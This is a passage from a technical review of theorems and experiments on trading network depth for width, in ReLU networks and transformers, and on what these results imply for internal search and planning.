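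(1/12) × (1 − *wd*/2^*d*)^(*k* − 1),

and this stays at or above 1/24 up to the stated width.

The cubes have to be extremely small. To keep the function from being steep, Safran scales everything up, which puts all the inputs at a distance of about 2 to the power of (*k* − 1)*d*³ from the origin, up to a constant factor in the exponent. With 20 inputs and *k* = 2, that exponent is 8,000 times the constant. The largest number that the standard 32-bit floating-point format can hold is about 2^128. Rescaling can reduce this distance only by making the function steeper.

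A second theorem by Safran, with ordinary inputs, gives a moderately steep function on a cube of side 2. A depth-4 network can compute this function with polynomial width, but a depth-3 network needs at least 2^(*d* − 1)/*d* neurons in its first layer. The bound applies only to exact computation, so a narrower depth-3 network might still approximate the function well.

### Width to the power of depth

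Exactness also matters in a tradeoff proved by Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*. The network receives *n* yes-or-no inputs, one for each of the first *n* prime numbers. It has to output the square root of the product of the primes whose input is "yes". A network of depth *n* + 1 can do this with constant width by multiplying in one factor per layer. Any network of width *w* and depth *d* that computes the function exactly must satisfy

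*w*^*d* ≥ *c* · 2^*n*

for some constant *c*.

The proof counts paths from input to output. For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either off or passes its sum through unchanged. The output is therefore the sum of the weights of all paths with no switched-off neuron, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. Every output is a sum of some of the same roughly *w*^*d* numbers. But the 2^*n* square roots are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. Sums of *m* fixed numbers can give at most *m* independent values, so the network needs on the order of 2^*n* paths.

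Doubling the depth reduces the required width to its square root. With 1,000 inputs, a network with ten layers needs a width of about 2^100, but one with a hundred layers needs only about 1,024, which is less than the vector size of many language models. A network can come close to this width by multiplying in ten factors per layer. Each layer then has one neuron for each of the 1,024 patterns of ten inputs, plus some neurons to carry the remaining inputs forward.

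Only an infinitely precise answer needs great depth, so a shallow network can also avoid the bound by rounding. It can add the logarithms of the factors and then exponentiate, which takes a constant number of layers. Krishnan and Mossel note that a constant-depth circuit whose size is polynomial in *N* can compute the first *N* binary digits of the answer.

### How close this comes to search

Mathematicians designed all these functions to be hard for shallow networks, and none is a planning task. A planner rarely needs infinitely many digits or inputs at extremely large distances, so it is unclear whether the theorems apply to planning at all.

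The closest link between these theorems and serial search is a control problem built by Dong and colleagues. Its state is one number between 0 and 1, and at each step the agent chooses between two actions. Both double the state and drop the whole-number part, which deletes the first binary digit and moves the others one place forward. The second action also adds 2^(−*H*), where *H* is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. The agent earns a reward whenever the first digit is 1.

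Apart from carries, the agent's choice affects only a digit that will reach the front *H* steps later. The best policy takes the second action, which flips digit *H* + 1, exactly when that digit is 0. Each action changes the state through a function with at most three linear pieces, but the best policy has 2^(*H* + 1) pieces. No network of constant depth and polynomial width can achieve 92 percent of the best possible reward once *H* is large. If the agent simulates *k* steps ahead and then uses a learned value function, its policy can have 2^*k* times as many pieces, so each planning step can double the number of pieces, as a layer of the sawtooth network does.

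This problem has the same weakness as the sawtooth, because an agent given the digits separately would only have to read one of them. But Dong and colleagues also generated simple one-dimensional problems at random, and many had value functions far more complex than their rules. They suspect many real control problems are similar, though they note that the reverse can also happen.

A search also has to pick the best of its candidates, which means computing a maximum. According to Safran, one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers exactly, two hidden layers can do it for up to ten, and nobody knows whether two are enough for eleven or more. Comparing candidates in pairs and keeping the larger each time works for any number of candidates, with logarithmic depth. For depth-3 networks, the known lower bound on width is only quadratic in the number of candidates. So these theorems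 don't show that choosing among many candidates takes either great depth or exponential width.

### Why nobody has proved more

A separation for functions that are not steep, on inputs of ordinary size and with tolerance for small errors, would be more informative, but proving one would require solving old problems in circuit theory. A threshold circuit is a network with yes-or-no inputs in which each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The power of these circuits is poorly understood even at small depth. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, from 2026, puts the best known lower bound for unrestricted depth-2 threshold circuits at roughly *n*^2.5 gates and reports that at depth 3 nobody has proved that any explicit function needs more than polynomial size.

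*Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) shows that a deeper network with small weights can simulate any ReLU network of constant depth and polynomial width, and that most layers of the simulating network work as a threshold circuit. If a function provably needs a deep ReLU network, this threshold circuit must also be deep. Under mild conditions, separating ReLU networks of depth *k* from those of some larger constant depth, for any *k* ≥ 4, would therefore separate threshold circuits of depth *k* − 2 from deeper ones.

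For *k* = 4 and *k* = 5, that would settle long-open questions. From *k* = 6 on, there is a further obstacle. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that the usual style of circuit proof cannot work against circuits that can generate pseudorandom functions, and depth-4 threshold circuits can probably generate them. This obstacle does not apply to separating depth 4 from depth 3, which Safran considers the most promising next step.

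In *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021), Vardi, Reichman and colleagues call a function benign if it is only moderately steep and a computer can approximate it in exponential time or less. They show that finding even one benign function that depth-4 networks of polynomial size provably cannot approximate would settle an open problem. So nobody can yet rule out that three hidden layers of polynomial width are enough for every benign function, although the conjectures about inherently serial problems suggest that they are not.

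The proved separations avoid the barrier because Telgarsky's function is too steep for it to apply and Safran's inputs are too far from the origin. Krishnan and Mossel rely on exact real outputs, and they show that the same kind of result for yes-or-no outputs would give a new lower bound for threshold circuits. A planner that has to name a move also gives a discrete answer, so an unconditional proof that it needs many layers is probably a long way off.

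### Smooth targets

A network with one hidden layer can approximate a smooth function without enormous width if moderate errors are acceptable. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* for any function on a *d*-dimensional cube whose slope is at most *L*. The width needed for a root-mean-square error of *ε* is polynomial in *d* when *L*/*ε* is fixed. The neurons' input weights can be random, so only the output weights need to fit the target. The proof drops the function's high-frequency waves, which are weak because the function is smooth, and builds each remaining wave from many ReLUs.

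The exponent of that polynomial grows like (*L*/*ε*)², so halving the allowed error roughly quadruples the exponent. The guarantee also covers only the average error, and a smooth function of many inputs tends to stay near its mean. If the slope is at most 1, outputting the mean everywhere already keeps the error to at most about 0.64. A rough evaluation of a chess position might well be smooth enough for the result to help. The best move often isn't smooth enough, since shifting one pawn can turn a winning combination into a blunder.

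### Whether training finds the deep solution

These theorems all concern whether suitable weights exist. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, asked when gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, can find them. They used fractals such as the Cantor set, made by cutting the middle out of an interval, then out of each remaining interval, and so on for *n* rounds. The network has to tell points in the remaining intervals from points in the gaps. When *n* is 20, a network of depth 41 and width 10 can do this by repeatedly folding the two halves of the set onto each other, and a network of depth 6 can do it with a width of 5,120.

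Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the examples come from. If they all come from the smallest gaps, a randomly initialized network almost certainly has no bend inside any of the tiny intervals containing them. The network is then linear across each interval, and a straight line can't separate the middle of an interval from its two sides. The average gradient is zero, so the network's predictions stay no better than chance, even if it is deep enough to represent the answer.

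If the examples come from gaps of all sizes, a shallow network can correctly classify those from the large gaps, so training can make early progress. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional version with five rounds. Wide enough depth-5 networks reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. Accuracy fell sharply as they moved the examples towards the finest gaps, though sufficiently wide networks were unaffected on one fractal, the Sierpinski triangle.

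*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version. Gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn a function, such as Telgarsky's sawtooth, if no depth-3 network can approximate it even slightly better than guessing. The proof assumes exact gradients and smooth neurons instead of ReLUs. It does not extend to training on one random example at a time, which can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm. It also does not cover Eldan and Shamir's function, which shallow networks seem able to approximate roughly. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, also from 2021, proves that gradient training does learn a related target, the indicator of a ball (1 inside, 0 outside).

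If the same pattern holds for planning, training should find a deep search most easily where a shallow one already helps. In many games, each extra move of look-ahead lowers the error. But with a combination lock, a partly correct code fails just like any other wrong code, so gradient training would have no partial progress to build on.

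## Theorems on trading depth for width in transformers

In a transformer, attention lets each token position read from many others within one layer, so a shallow transformer may easily solve a problem that a shallow feedforward network can't. Theorists have worked out how the number of layers, the vector size and the number of token positions must grow with the input length *n* for particular tasks. Their results seem to conflict. Some theorems imply that no polynomial increase in width can replace a number of layers that grows like log *n*. Others show that transformers with two layers and fairly modest vectors can solve graph problems of any size.

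### The class TC0

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for every input length *n* and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with *n*. The circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and a gate can have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count within a single layer. Adding a list of numbers, multiplying two numbers and sorting are all in TC0. If the depth may grow like (log *n*)^*d*, the class is TC^*d*, and these classes together make up NC.

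*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) builds on a result that William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the text, a TC0 circuit can compute its forward pass. Each layer only adds, multiplies, divides and exponentiates such numbers, and threshold circuits can do all of that in constant depth. The depth of the whole circuit is therefore proportional to the number of layers, however long the text is.

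*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends this result to wide transformers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers still solves only problems in TC0 when its vector size or number of filler tokens grows as a polynomial in *n*. TC0 already allows circuits of polynomial size, so vectors of *n*³ numbers make the circuit larger without making it deeper or taking it out of the class. To get beyond TC0 at fixed depth, a transformer would need width that grows faster than every polynomial, as it does in a complete lookup table.

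The theorem also requires uniformity. If the vectors grow with *n*, each input length has its own network with its own weights, and a program whose memory grows only logarithmically with *n* must be able to write out those weights. Without this rule, the network for each length could contain the answer. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, give the extreme example of deciding whether the *n*th program on a list ever halts. No algorithm can do this for every *n*, but a separate network for each *n* needs to store only the one-bit answer.

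### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens make a fixed-depth transformer more powerful, within the limits of TC0. Attention compares about *n*² pairs of positions in each layer, and Svete and colleagues note that it is unclear how a transformer without filler tokens could do about *n*³ operations in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

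In the proof, each filler token stands for one way of assigning input positions to the variables of a logical formula. With *k* variables and *n* positions, *n*^*k* tokens cover every assignment. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula for all the assignments in parallel.

For example, consider searching for a forced win in a short game. Suppose the input lists 30 possible moves, one per token, and a fixed rule decides which sequences of three moves win for the first player. The first player can force a win if there is an opening move such that, for every reply, some third move wins. This formula has three variables, so 27,000 filler tokens can each hold one line of play. A few layers apply the rule to all the lines, and three more work back through the three choices. In this construction, a game with one more move needs another layer and 30 times as many tokens.

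Once a transformer has polynomially many filler tokens, larger vectors don't enlarge the class of problems it can solve. Svete and colleagues proved this for vectors of constant, logarithmic and polynomial size, provided that each position has on the order of log *n* bits in total, enough to tell the positions apart. Precision matters more than vector size, because padded transformers with a fixed number of layers reach only AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates, if every value has a fixed number of bits. With log *n* bits per value they reach TC0, and more bits don't enlarge the class further.

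Looping enlarges the class of problems that padded transformers can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, for every *d* of at least 1, padded transformers that repeat a block of layers on the order of (log *n*)^*d* times can solve exactly the problems in TC^*d*. Even with padding and looping, a transformer whose depth is a power of log *n* can solve only problems in NC, so it cannot solve P-complete problems unless NC equals P.

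### Simulating a finite automaton in a few layers

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its current state and the symbol determine its next state. A character in a simple maze is an automaton whose states are the squares and whose symbols are the moves. Finding the state after *T* symbols by reading them in order takes *T* steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer with on the order of log *T* layers can find this state for any finite automaton. The width of the transformer's vectors grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of its feedforward blocks grows in proportion to the square of that number.

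The construction stores functions instead of states. If the automaton has three states, each symbol has a small table listing where each state leads. The network merges the tables of neighbouring symbols into tables for two steps, then for four, and so on. Storing the effect of every long stretch of symbols in advance would take exponential width, as it did for Rule 110.

For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with *T*. One layer can determine whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones, because its attention can count the ones and its feedforward block can look up whether the count is odd. Tracking a walker on a line with a wall at each end takes two layers. A step into a wall has no effect, so counting all the left and right moves can give the wrong position. The network instead finds the last contact with a wall and counts from there. Liu and colleagues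 proved that a constant number of layers is enough for every automaton that can be built from counters and resettable memories, although the width may grow exponentially with the number of states.

Some automata probably have no constant-depth shortcut, such as one that tracks the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. Liu and colleagues showed that no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and log *T* bits of precision can do this for every sequence length *T* unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal. NC1 is the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. Theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

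The construction for logarithmic depth needed different weights for each input length and left out the residual connections. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal removed both restrictions. Their transformer has fixed weights and recognizes any regular language, which is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognize. It repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ *n* times and then applies nine more. If the layers need not repeat, the total is

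4 × log₂ *n* (rounded up) + 5.

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for strings of 262,144. Adding four layers doubles the string length the formula covers. If depth is fixed, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the string length to recognize the hardest regular languages, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

An automaton that runs through a given list of moves evaluates one plan but does not choose among plans. In the tree with 81 plans, these shortcuts would make the parallel evaluators much shallower if the world has few enough states. The general construction needs room for every state, so it would be too large for the puzzle with 50 switches and 10^15 states. A network might still track the switches separately if they don't affect one another.

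Liu and colleagues also checked whether training finds shortcuts. They trained small transformers with up to 16 layers on 100-symbol sequences from 19 automata. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy for every finite automaton they tried, including the one that shuffles five objects. But the models trained to tell whether the number of ones was odd or even failed when that number was unusual, apparently because they had learned to count the ones and look up the answer for familiar counts.

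### Finding a path and following a chain

Graph connectivity, also called reachability, is closer to search. Merrill and Sabharwal solve it for a graph with *n* nodes using

2 × log₂ *n* (rounded up) + 18

layers. They use *n*² token positions for the pairs of nodes and *n*³ filler tokens for the combinations of a start, a midpoint and an end. Each round of doubling takes two layers, one in which the filler tokens test the midpoints and one in which the pairs collect the results.

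With 32 layers, this method handles graphs of up to 128 nodes, using about 2.1 million filler tokens at that size. A graph of 1,000 nodes needs only six more layers but a billion filler tokens, so the number of tokens becomes the limit long before the number of layers does. If connectivity lies outside TC0, as standard conjectures imply, no fixed number of layers can solve it at polynomial width, so the few extra layers are probably necessary.

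A logarithmic number of written reasoning tokens is less useful than a logarithmic number of extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 if it writes only on the order of log *n* tokens before its answer. So few tokens can form only polynomially many texts. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form 1,024. A wide enough circuit can check all the possible texts in parallel, comparing each token with the one the model would have written at that point, and exactly one text passes. Width can replace the serial steps here because each step passes so little information to the next.

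Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a chain of lookups that they call the *k*-hop task. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* comes just before a *b*, so the answer after one hop is *b*. Starting from that *b*, the previous *b* comes just before a *c*, so the answer after two hops is *c*. A transformer can follow *k* hops with

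log₂ *k* (rounded down) + 2

layers, which comes to 6 layers for 16 hops and 11 for 1,000. It needs only one attention head per layer and vectors of constant size. All positions work at once, so each further layer can roughly double the distance that every position has covered along its own chain. A recurrent network, which reads the tokens one by one, needs at least *k* layers or a width on the order of *n*/*k*⁶.

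Sanford and colleagues also showed that the *k*-hop task requires on the order of log *k* layers if a conjecture about computer clusters is true. In the one-versus-two-cycle problem, many machines must determine whether a graph is a single ring or two rings of half the size. Each machine's memory is much smaller than the graph, and the machines exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of nodes. A cluster can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a much shallower transformer for the *k*-hop task would give a cluster algorithm that contradicts the conjecture. The bound applies when *k* grows like a power of *n* with exponent at most 1/2, and the number of heads times the vector size grows more slowly than *k*, for instance like *k*^0.9.

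The same link to clusters gives a transformer that solves connectivity with on the order of log *D* layers when no two connected nodes are more than *D* edges apart. Its vectors are much shorter than the input, and it uses no filler tokens. This saving depends on the generous assumption that each position can compute any function of its own vector, however much computation that takes. Sanford and colleagues point out that under this assumption depth loses its advantage once the vectors are as long as the input, because a single position can collect the whole input and compute the answer alone.

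### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a tradeoff between depth and width that holds without any unproved conjecture. The prompt describes *L* functions as tables, and the model has to apply them one after another, feeding each result into the next function. A transformer with *L* + 1 layers can do this at a size that grows only like a power of log *n*. With *L* layers, the number of heads times the vector size per head times the bits of precision must exceed

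*n*^(1/2^(4*L*)).

This is a polynomial in *n*, so the loss of a single layer makes the required size exponentially larger in the long run.

The order of the prompt makes the task hard. The function that the model must apply last comes first in the text, and the last token supplies an extra argument for most of the steps. A language model's attention covers only earlier text, so when the model processes the functions it will apply later, it has no information about which entry it will need and cannot combine the tables in advance. The bound holds even if the feedforward blocks can compute any function, and it covers mixture-of-experts layers, so adding neurons or experts does not remove it.

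At realistic sizes, however, the bound is very weak. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a prompt of a million tokens the size only has to exceed 1.06. The bound reaches 1,000 only when the prompt has 10^768 tokens. The theorem shows that depth and width are not interchangeable in principle, but it puts no useful limit on any existing model.

Chen and colleagues also note that a transformer that can read in both directions can do this task with on the order of log *L* layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a backward-looking transformer can imitate one that reads both ways, at the same depth, if it has about *n* filler tokens per layer after the prompt. Filler tokens should therefore reduce the depth for this task from about *L* to about log *L*, replacing many serial steps with a moderate amount of parallel work.

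### Constant depth with vectors as long as the graph

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers whose depth stays constant while their vectors grow with the graph. The transformer receives one token per node, containing a list of that node's edges. Many tasks then need only a few layers, though the vector width required varies by task.

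| Task on a graph with *n* nodes | Vector size at constant depth | Size for *n* = 1,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Count each node's edges | log *n* is enough | 10 |
| Find two nodes with edges in both directions, if each node has at most *d* edges | *d* log *n* is enough | 100 for *d* = 10 |
| Find two nodes with edges in both directions, in any graph | *n* is necessary and enough | 1,000 |
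| Tell one ring from two | *n* is enough, and nearly *n* is necessary if the cluster conjecture holds | 1,000 |
| Count the triangles | *n*^(5/3) is enough | 100,000 |
| Check whether given path fragments join into one cycle that uses every edge once | nearly *n*² is necessary if the cluster conjecture holds | 1,000,000 |

A vector of about *n*² numbers is enough for any task, because it can hold the entire graph. For general connectivity, vectors only slightly longer than *n* are enough. The transformer compresses each token's list of edges with a random projection, and can still determine from the compressed lists, with high probability, whether the graph is connected.

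The method for counting triangles resembles a parallel search. It divides 1,000 nodes, for example, into ten groups of 100. Each token takes one combination of three groups, collects all the edges among those groups and counts the triangles they form. There are fewer combinations than tokens, so the count takes a constant number of layers.

Yehudai and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that for a transformer to find two nodes with edges in both directions, the product of its vector size, precision, number of heads and number of layers must be at least on the order of *n*. If the vectors are half as long, the transformer may need twice as many layers. Unusually, depth cannot give an exponential benefit on this task, because the difficulty lies in moving enough information between positions, and each layer can move only a fixed amount. The result depends on the input format,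 in which each token has to carry a whole row of edges.

### What each theorem counts as a layer

Yehudai and colleagues show that a transformer with two layers and linear width can distinguish a graph made of one ring from one made of two. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that, if graph connectivity lies outside TC0, constant-depth transformers cannot solve it even with polynomial width. Numerical precision does not explain the difference, because both results allow on the order of log *n* bits per number.

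The explanation is the feedforward block. Merrill and Sabharwal give it one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, as in a standard transformer. Yehudai and colleagues let it compute any function of the vector at its position, and they count only the attention layers. In their proof for the two rings, each node's position holds a vector with 3*n* entries, which lists the node's two neighbours in a part reserved for that node. One attention layer adds up these vectors, so a single position has the complete list of edges, and the feedforward block can then compute whether the graph is connected without further attention. They observe that a ReLU network of polynomial size can carry out a known connectivity algorithm, but they do not limit its number of hidden layers. If connectivity is outside TC0, that number has to grow with *n*, so the construction still needs serial steps, but they take place inside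 the feedforward block, whose depth the theorem doesn't count.

The papers also differ on uniformity. Merrill and Sabharwal require that a program with little memory be able to write out the weights, while Yehudai and colleagues do not. This difference could matter in principle, as the halting example shows, but the two-layer solution doesn't depend on it. That solution uses an ordinary algorithm, and theorists expect connectivity to lie outside TC0 even when each input length may have an unrelated circuit.

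The lower bounds proved by Sanford, Chen and their colleagues hold even when every position has unlimited computing power, so they apply to real transformers too. But a construction that relies on that unlimited power may need many more layers in practice.

Real graphs can still be small enough for width to help a lot. Yehudai and colleagues point out that graphs in many common datasets, including molecular ones, average fewer than 40 nodes. A vector with 1,600 entries can hold a table of all pairs of nodes in a 40-node graph. One standard feedforward block with 64,000 neurons can check every possible midpoint for every pair and count those that connect it, and the next block can convert each count to yes or no. Six rounds of this cover every possible path, so 12 layers are enough at a single token position. A language model with vectors of 16,000 numbers typically has 64,000-neuron blocks,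 although training would have to devote them entirely to this task.

### Choosing the next step of a search

The tasks so far have a fixed procedure, but *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The transformer writes down each node it visits, so a single forward pass only has to choose the next node. To do this, it must find the current node's edges, skip the nodes it has already visited, and go back if no unvisited neighbors are left.

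The theorems are stated in terms of a layer's representation size, which is the number of heads times the vector size times the bits per number. This is roughly how many bits attention can deliver to one position in one layer. On dense graphs with *N* nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a representation size of at least order *N*² to choose the next step, while a two-layer transformer can do it with about *N* log *N*. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, that is a million bits for one layer and about ten thousand for two.

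The second layer saves so much because the prompt lists each edge as two tokens, its source and then its target. With one layer, the last position can read a target token but cannot match it to its source, so it has to take in information about nearly all the edges. A two-layer transformer first copies each source into the token of its target. In the second layer, one head finds the edges that leave the current node, adds their targets as candidates and subtracts the nodes already visited. Another head adds the node to backtrack to as a candidate with a lower score, so that it is chosen only if no unvisited neighbour remains.

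This result is about width alone. Ma and Sojoudi stress that two layers save neither parameters nor running time, since both designs have *N* × *N* weight matrices and a dense graph takes about *N*² tokens to describe. The width needed with two layers is close to the minimum possible, because the vector must at least record which of the *N* nodes the search has visited. They also proved that gradient training can find the second layer's attention weights, given a fixed first layer and a carefully designed set of examples.

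More layers let the transformer look further ahead before it chooses. For *k* ≥ 3, a *k*-layer transformer can check whether an unvisited neighbour leads to the goal within a total look-ahead of

1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

edges, counting the edge to the neighbour itself.

| Layers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in edges | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 |

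The first two layers record the edges and collect each node's neighbours, and the last layer makes the choice. Each layer in between doubles the distance searched from each node. This works only because the vectors have a slot for each of the *N* nodes, so a position can hold the set of all nodes within that distance. The construction also uses attention that reads in both directions, unlike the attention in a language model.

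Ma and Sojoudi caution that greater look-ahead does not guarantee a shorter search. The test shows only whether the goal is within range, not how far away it is. With ten layers, neighbours one edge and 128 edges from the goal both pass, and the transformer takes whichever has the lower number. If the goal is out of range, the search continues as it would without look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi prove an efficiency bound only for a stronger rule, which always moves to the neighbour closest to the goal.

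## Training experiments that vary depth and width

Researchers have also trained networks of different shapes on the same task to see which of them learn it. Most of these experiments hold the number of parameters fixed. A standard transformer has about

12 × number of layers × (vector size)²

parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Halving the number of layers therefore frees enough parameters for vectors 1.4 times as long, and going from 20 layers to 4 allows vectors 2.2 times as long. An experiment with matched parameters tests modest widening, nowhere near the polynomial or exponential widths that appear in the theorems.

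### Generated school mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each problem defines a set of quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, with one sentence per quantity, in random order. The model must find one of the quantities. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers stay small. The problems follow more than 90 trillion solution patterns, too many for a model of this size to memorize.

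The models write their solutions step by step, but the solutions they train on include only the quantities that the answer depends on. A model therefore has to identify the necessary quantities before it writes them down. One way to do this is to trace the dependencies backwards from the question, which is a small graph search. The training texts never include this search, so the model has to do it inside its forward passes.

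Ye and colleagues compared five depths at each of two parameter counts, the larger about twice the smaller. The scores below are averages over all their tests, including easy problems and problems longer than any in training.

| Layers | Vector size, smaller models | Average score | Vector size, larger models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
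| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

Going from 4 layers to 8 added 18 points at the smaller size and 23 at the larger, even though the vectors became shorter. Doubling the parameters by widening the model, with the number of layers fixed, never added more than 2.5 points, and at 4 layers it lowered the score. Since a wider network can represent whatever a narrower one can, that drop must come from training or chance. Adding layers beyond 8 also brought only small gains.

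The gap is much larger on the hardest problems, which take 32 operations, though the models had trained on problems with at most 21. With the question at the end, the 4-layer model with vectors of 1,920 numbers solved 27.3 percent of these 32-operation problems. The 20-layer model with vectors of 576 numbers solved 87.4 percent with less than half the parameters. The difference per operation is smaller than the difference in scores, because one error spoils a whole solution. If errors were independent, the scores would correspond to about 96.0 and 99.6 percent accuracy per operation.

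The position of the question also matters. With the question first, the wide 4-layer model solved 53.2 percent of the hardest problems, nearly twice as many as with the question last, while the 20-layer model stayed at about 87 percent. Putting the question first probably lets a model start marking relevant quantities at many token positions as it processes the text, which leaves less for the layers to do at the end.

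To see how the search proceeds, Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors, on each layer of a 20-layer model. The probes predicted whether a given quantity was necessary for answering the question. Probes on early layers were accurate for quantities close to the question in the chain of dependencies, and probes on later layers were accurate for quantities further away, up to eight steps. This fits a search that moves outward from the question as the signal passes through the layers. Ye and colleagues warn against equating one layer with one step, since a single layer may perform several. They also note that a shallower model would be enough if the training solutions included the steps of tracing back from the question.

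A probe can find information that the model never uses. But when a model included an unnecessary quantity in its solution, the probe had usually already classified that quantity as necessary, which suggests that the model uses this information.

The models also do a lot of parallel work that the training solutions don't require. Before the model reads the question, a probe can predict with about 99 percent accuracy whether any quantity depends on any other. Always answering "no" would score 83 percent. The model therefore seems to fill in something like the table of all pairs in the repeated-doubling algorithm, although it needs only a few of the entries.

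### Separating steps from parameters

An extra layer adds both a serial step and more parameters, so an ordinary comparison of depths cannot show which of the two helps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) separated them by looping the same layers, which adds serial steps without adding parameters. It used a simpler version of the school problems, with symbols instead of English and chains of dependencies at most four steps long. Answers are modulo 7, so guessing scores about 14 percent.

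| Passes through a layer | All layers distinct | One layer, looped | Two layers, looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 24.5% | – |
| 2 | 54.0% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 69.9% | 66.9% |
| 8 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.6% |

One layer looped eight times did as well as eight distinct layers with eight times the parameters, so depth helped on this task by providing sequential steps. Most of the gain came by the fourth pass, which is consistent with the dependency chains' maximum length of four.

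Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern on two other tasks. A 12-layer model learned to add 32 three-digit numbers with 100 percent accuracy. A single layer scored 0.0 percent when run once and 99.6 percent when looped 12 times. On the multi-hop task, in which the model follows a chain of lookups through a text, a model with six distinct layers scored 99.6 percent on 32 hops, and one layer looped six times scored 99.5 percent. A single layer run once scored 49.0 percent, where guessing scores at least 25 percent.

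The construction that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved correct uses seven layers for 32 hops, one more than these trained models needed. The texts used only four different letters, which probably made shortcuts easier to find.

These experiments show that more steps can make up for having fewer parameters. They do not show whether a much wider layer could make up for having fewer steps, because none of them widened the single layer.

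### How much a wider network gains on the multi-hop task

Sanford and colleagues tested that directly on a small scale. They trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers to follow up to 16 hops through texts of 100 tokens, again with four letters. The narrower models had 4 heads and vectors of 128 numbers. Two layers were enough for 1 hop, three for 2, four for 4, five for 8 and six for 16. These depths exactly match their theoretical construction, so ordinary training produced solutions as shallow as the one they had designed by hand.

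A second set of models had 8 heads and vectors of 256 numbers. A wider model did roughly as well as a narrower one with one more layer, so width replaced a serial step here, but it required many more parameters. Adding a sixth layer to the narrower five-layer model takes about 200,000 parameters, while doubling its heads and vector size takes about 3 million, or 15 times as many. For the two-layer model, doubling takes 6 times as many parameters as adding a layer.

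Sanford and colleagues summarize their results with a rule of thumb. A model learns to follow *k* hops when

number of layers × log(vector size)

is large enough compared with log *k*. Width to the power of depth has to keep up with *k*, as it did with the number of teeth in Telgarsky's sawtooth. By this rule, doubling the vectors from 128 to 256 numbers is worth 14 percent more layers, while doubling them from 8,192 to 16,384 is worth only 8 percent. Two widths are too few to establish such a rule, and nobody should extend it to large models with much confidence.

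The set-up probably overstates the benefit of width. Even the narrower models had more numbers in each vector than there were tokens in the text, so a single position could do much of the computation alone. Sanford and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they used longer vectors than the task required because this made training easier. They ran all the experiments on a laptop. When they limited the training data to 1,000 or 3,000 examples, deeper models also generalized better than shallower ones.

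### Graph tasks on which shallow models keep up

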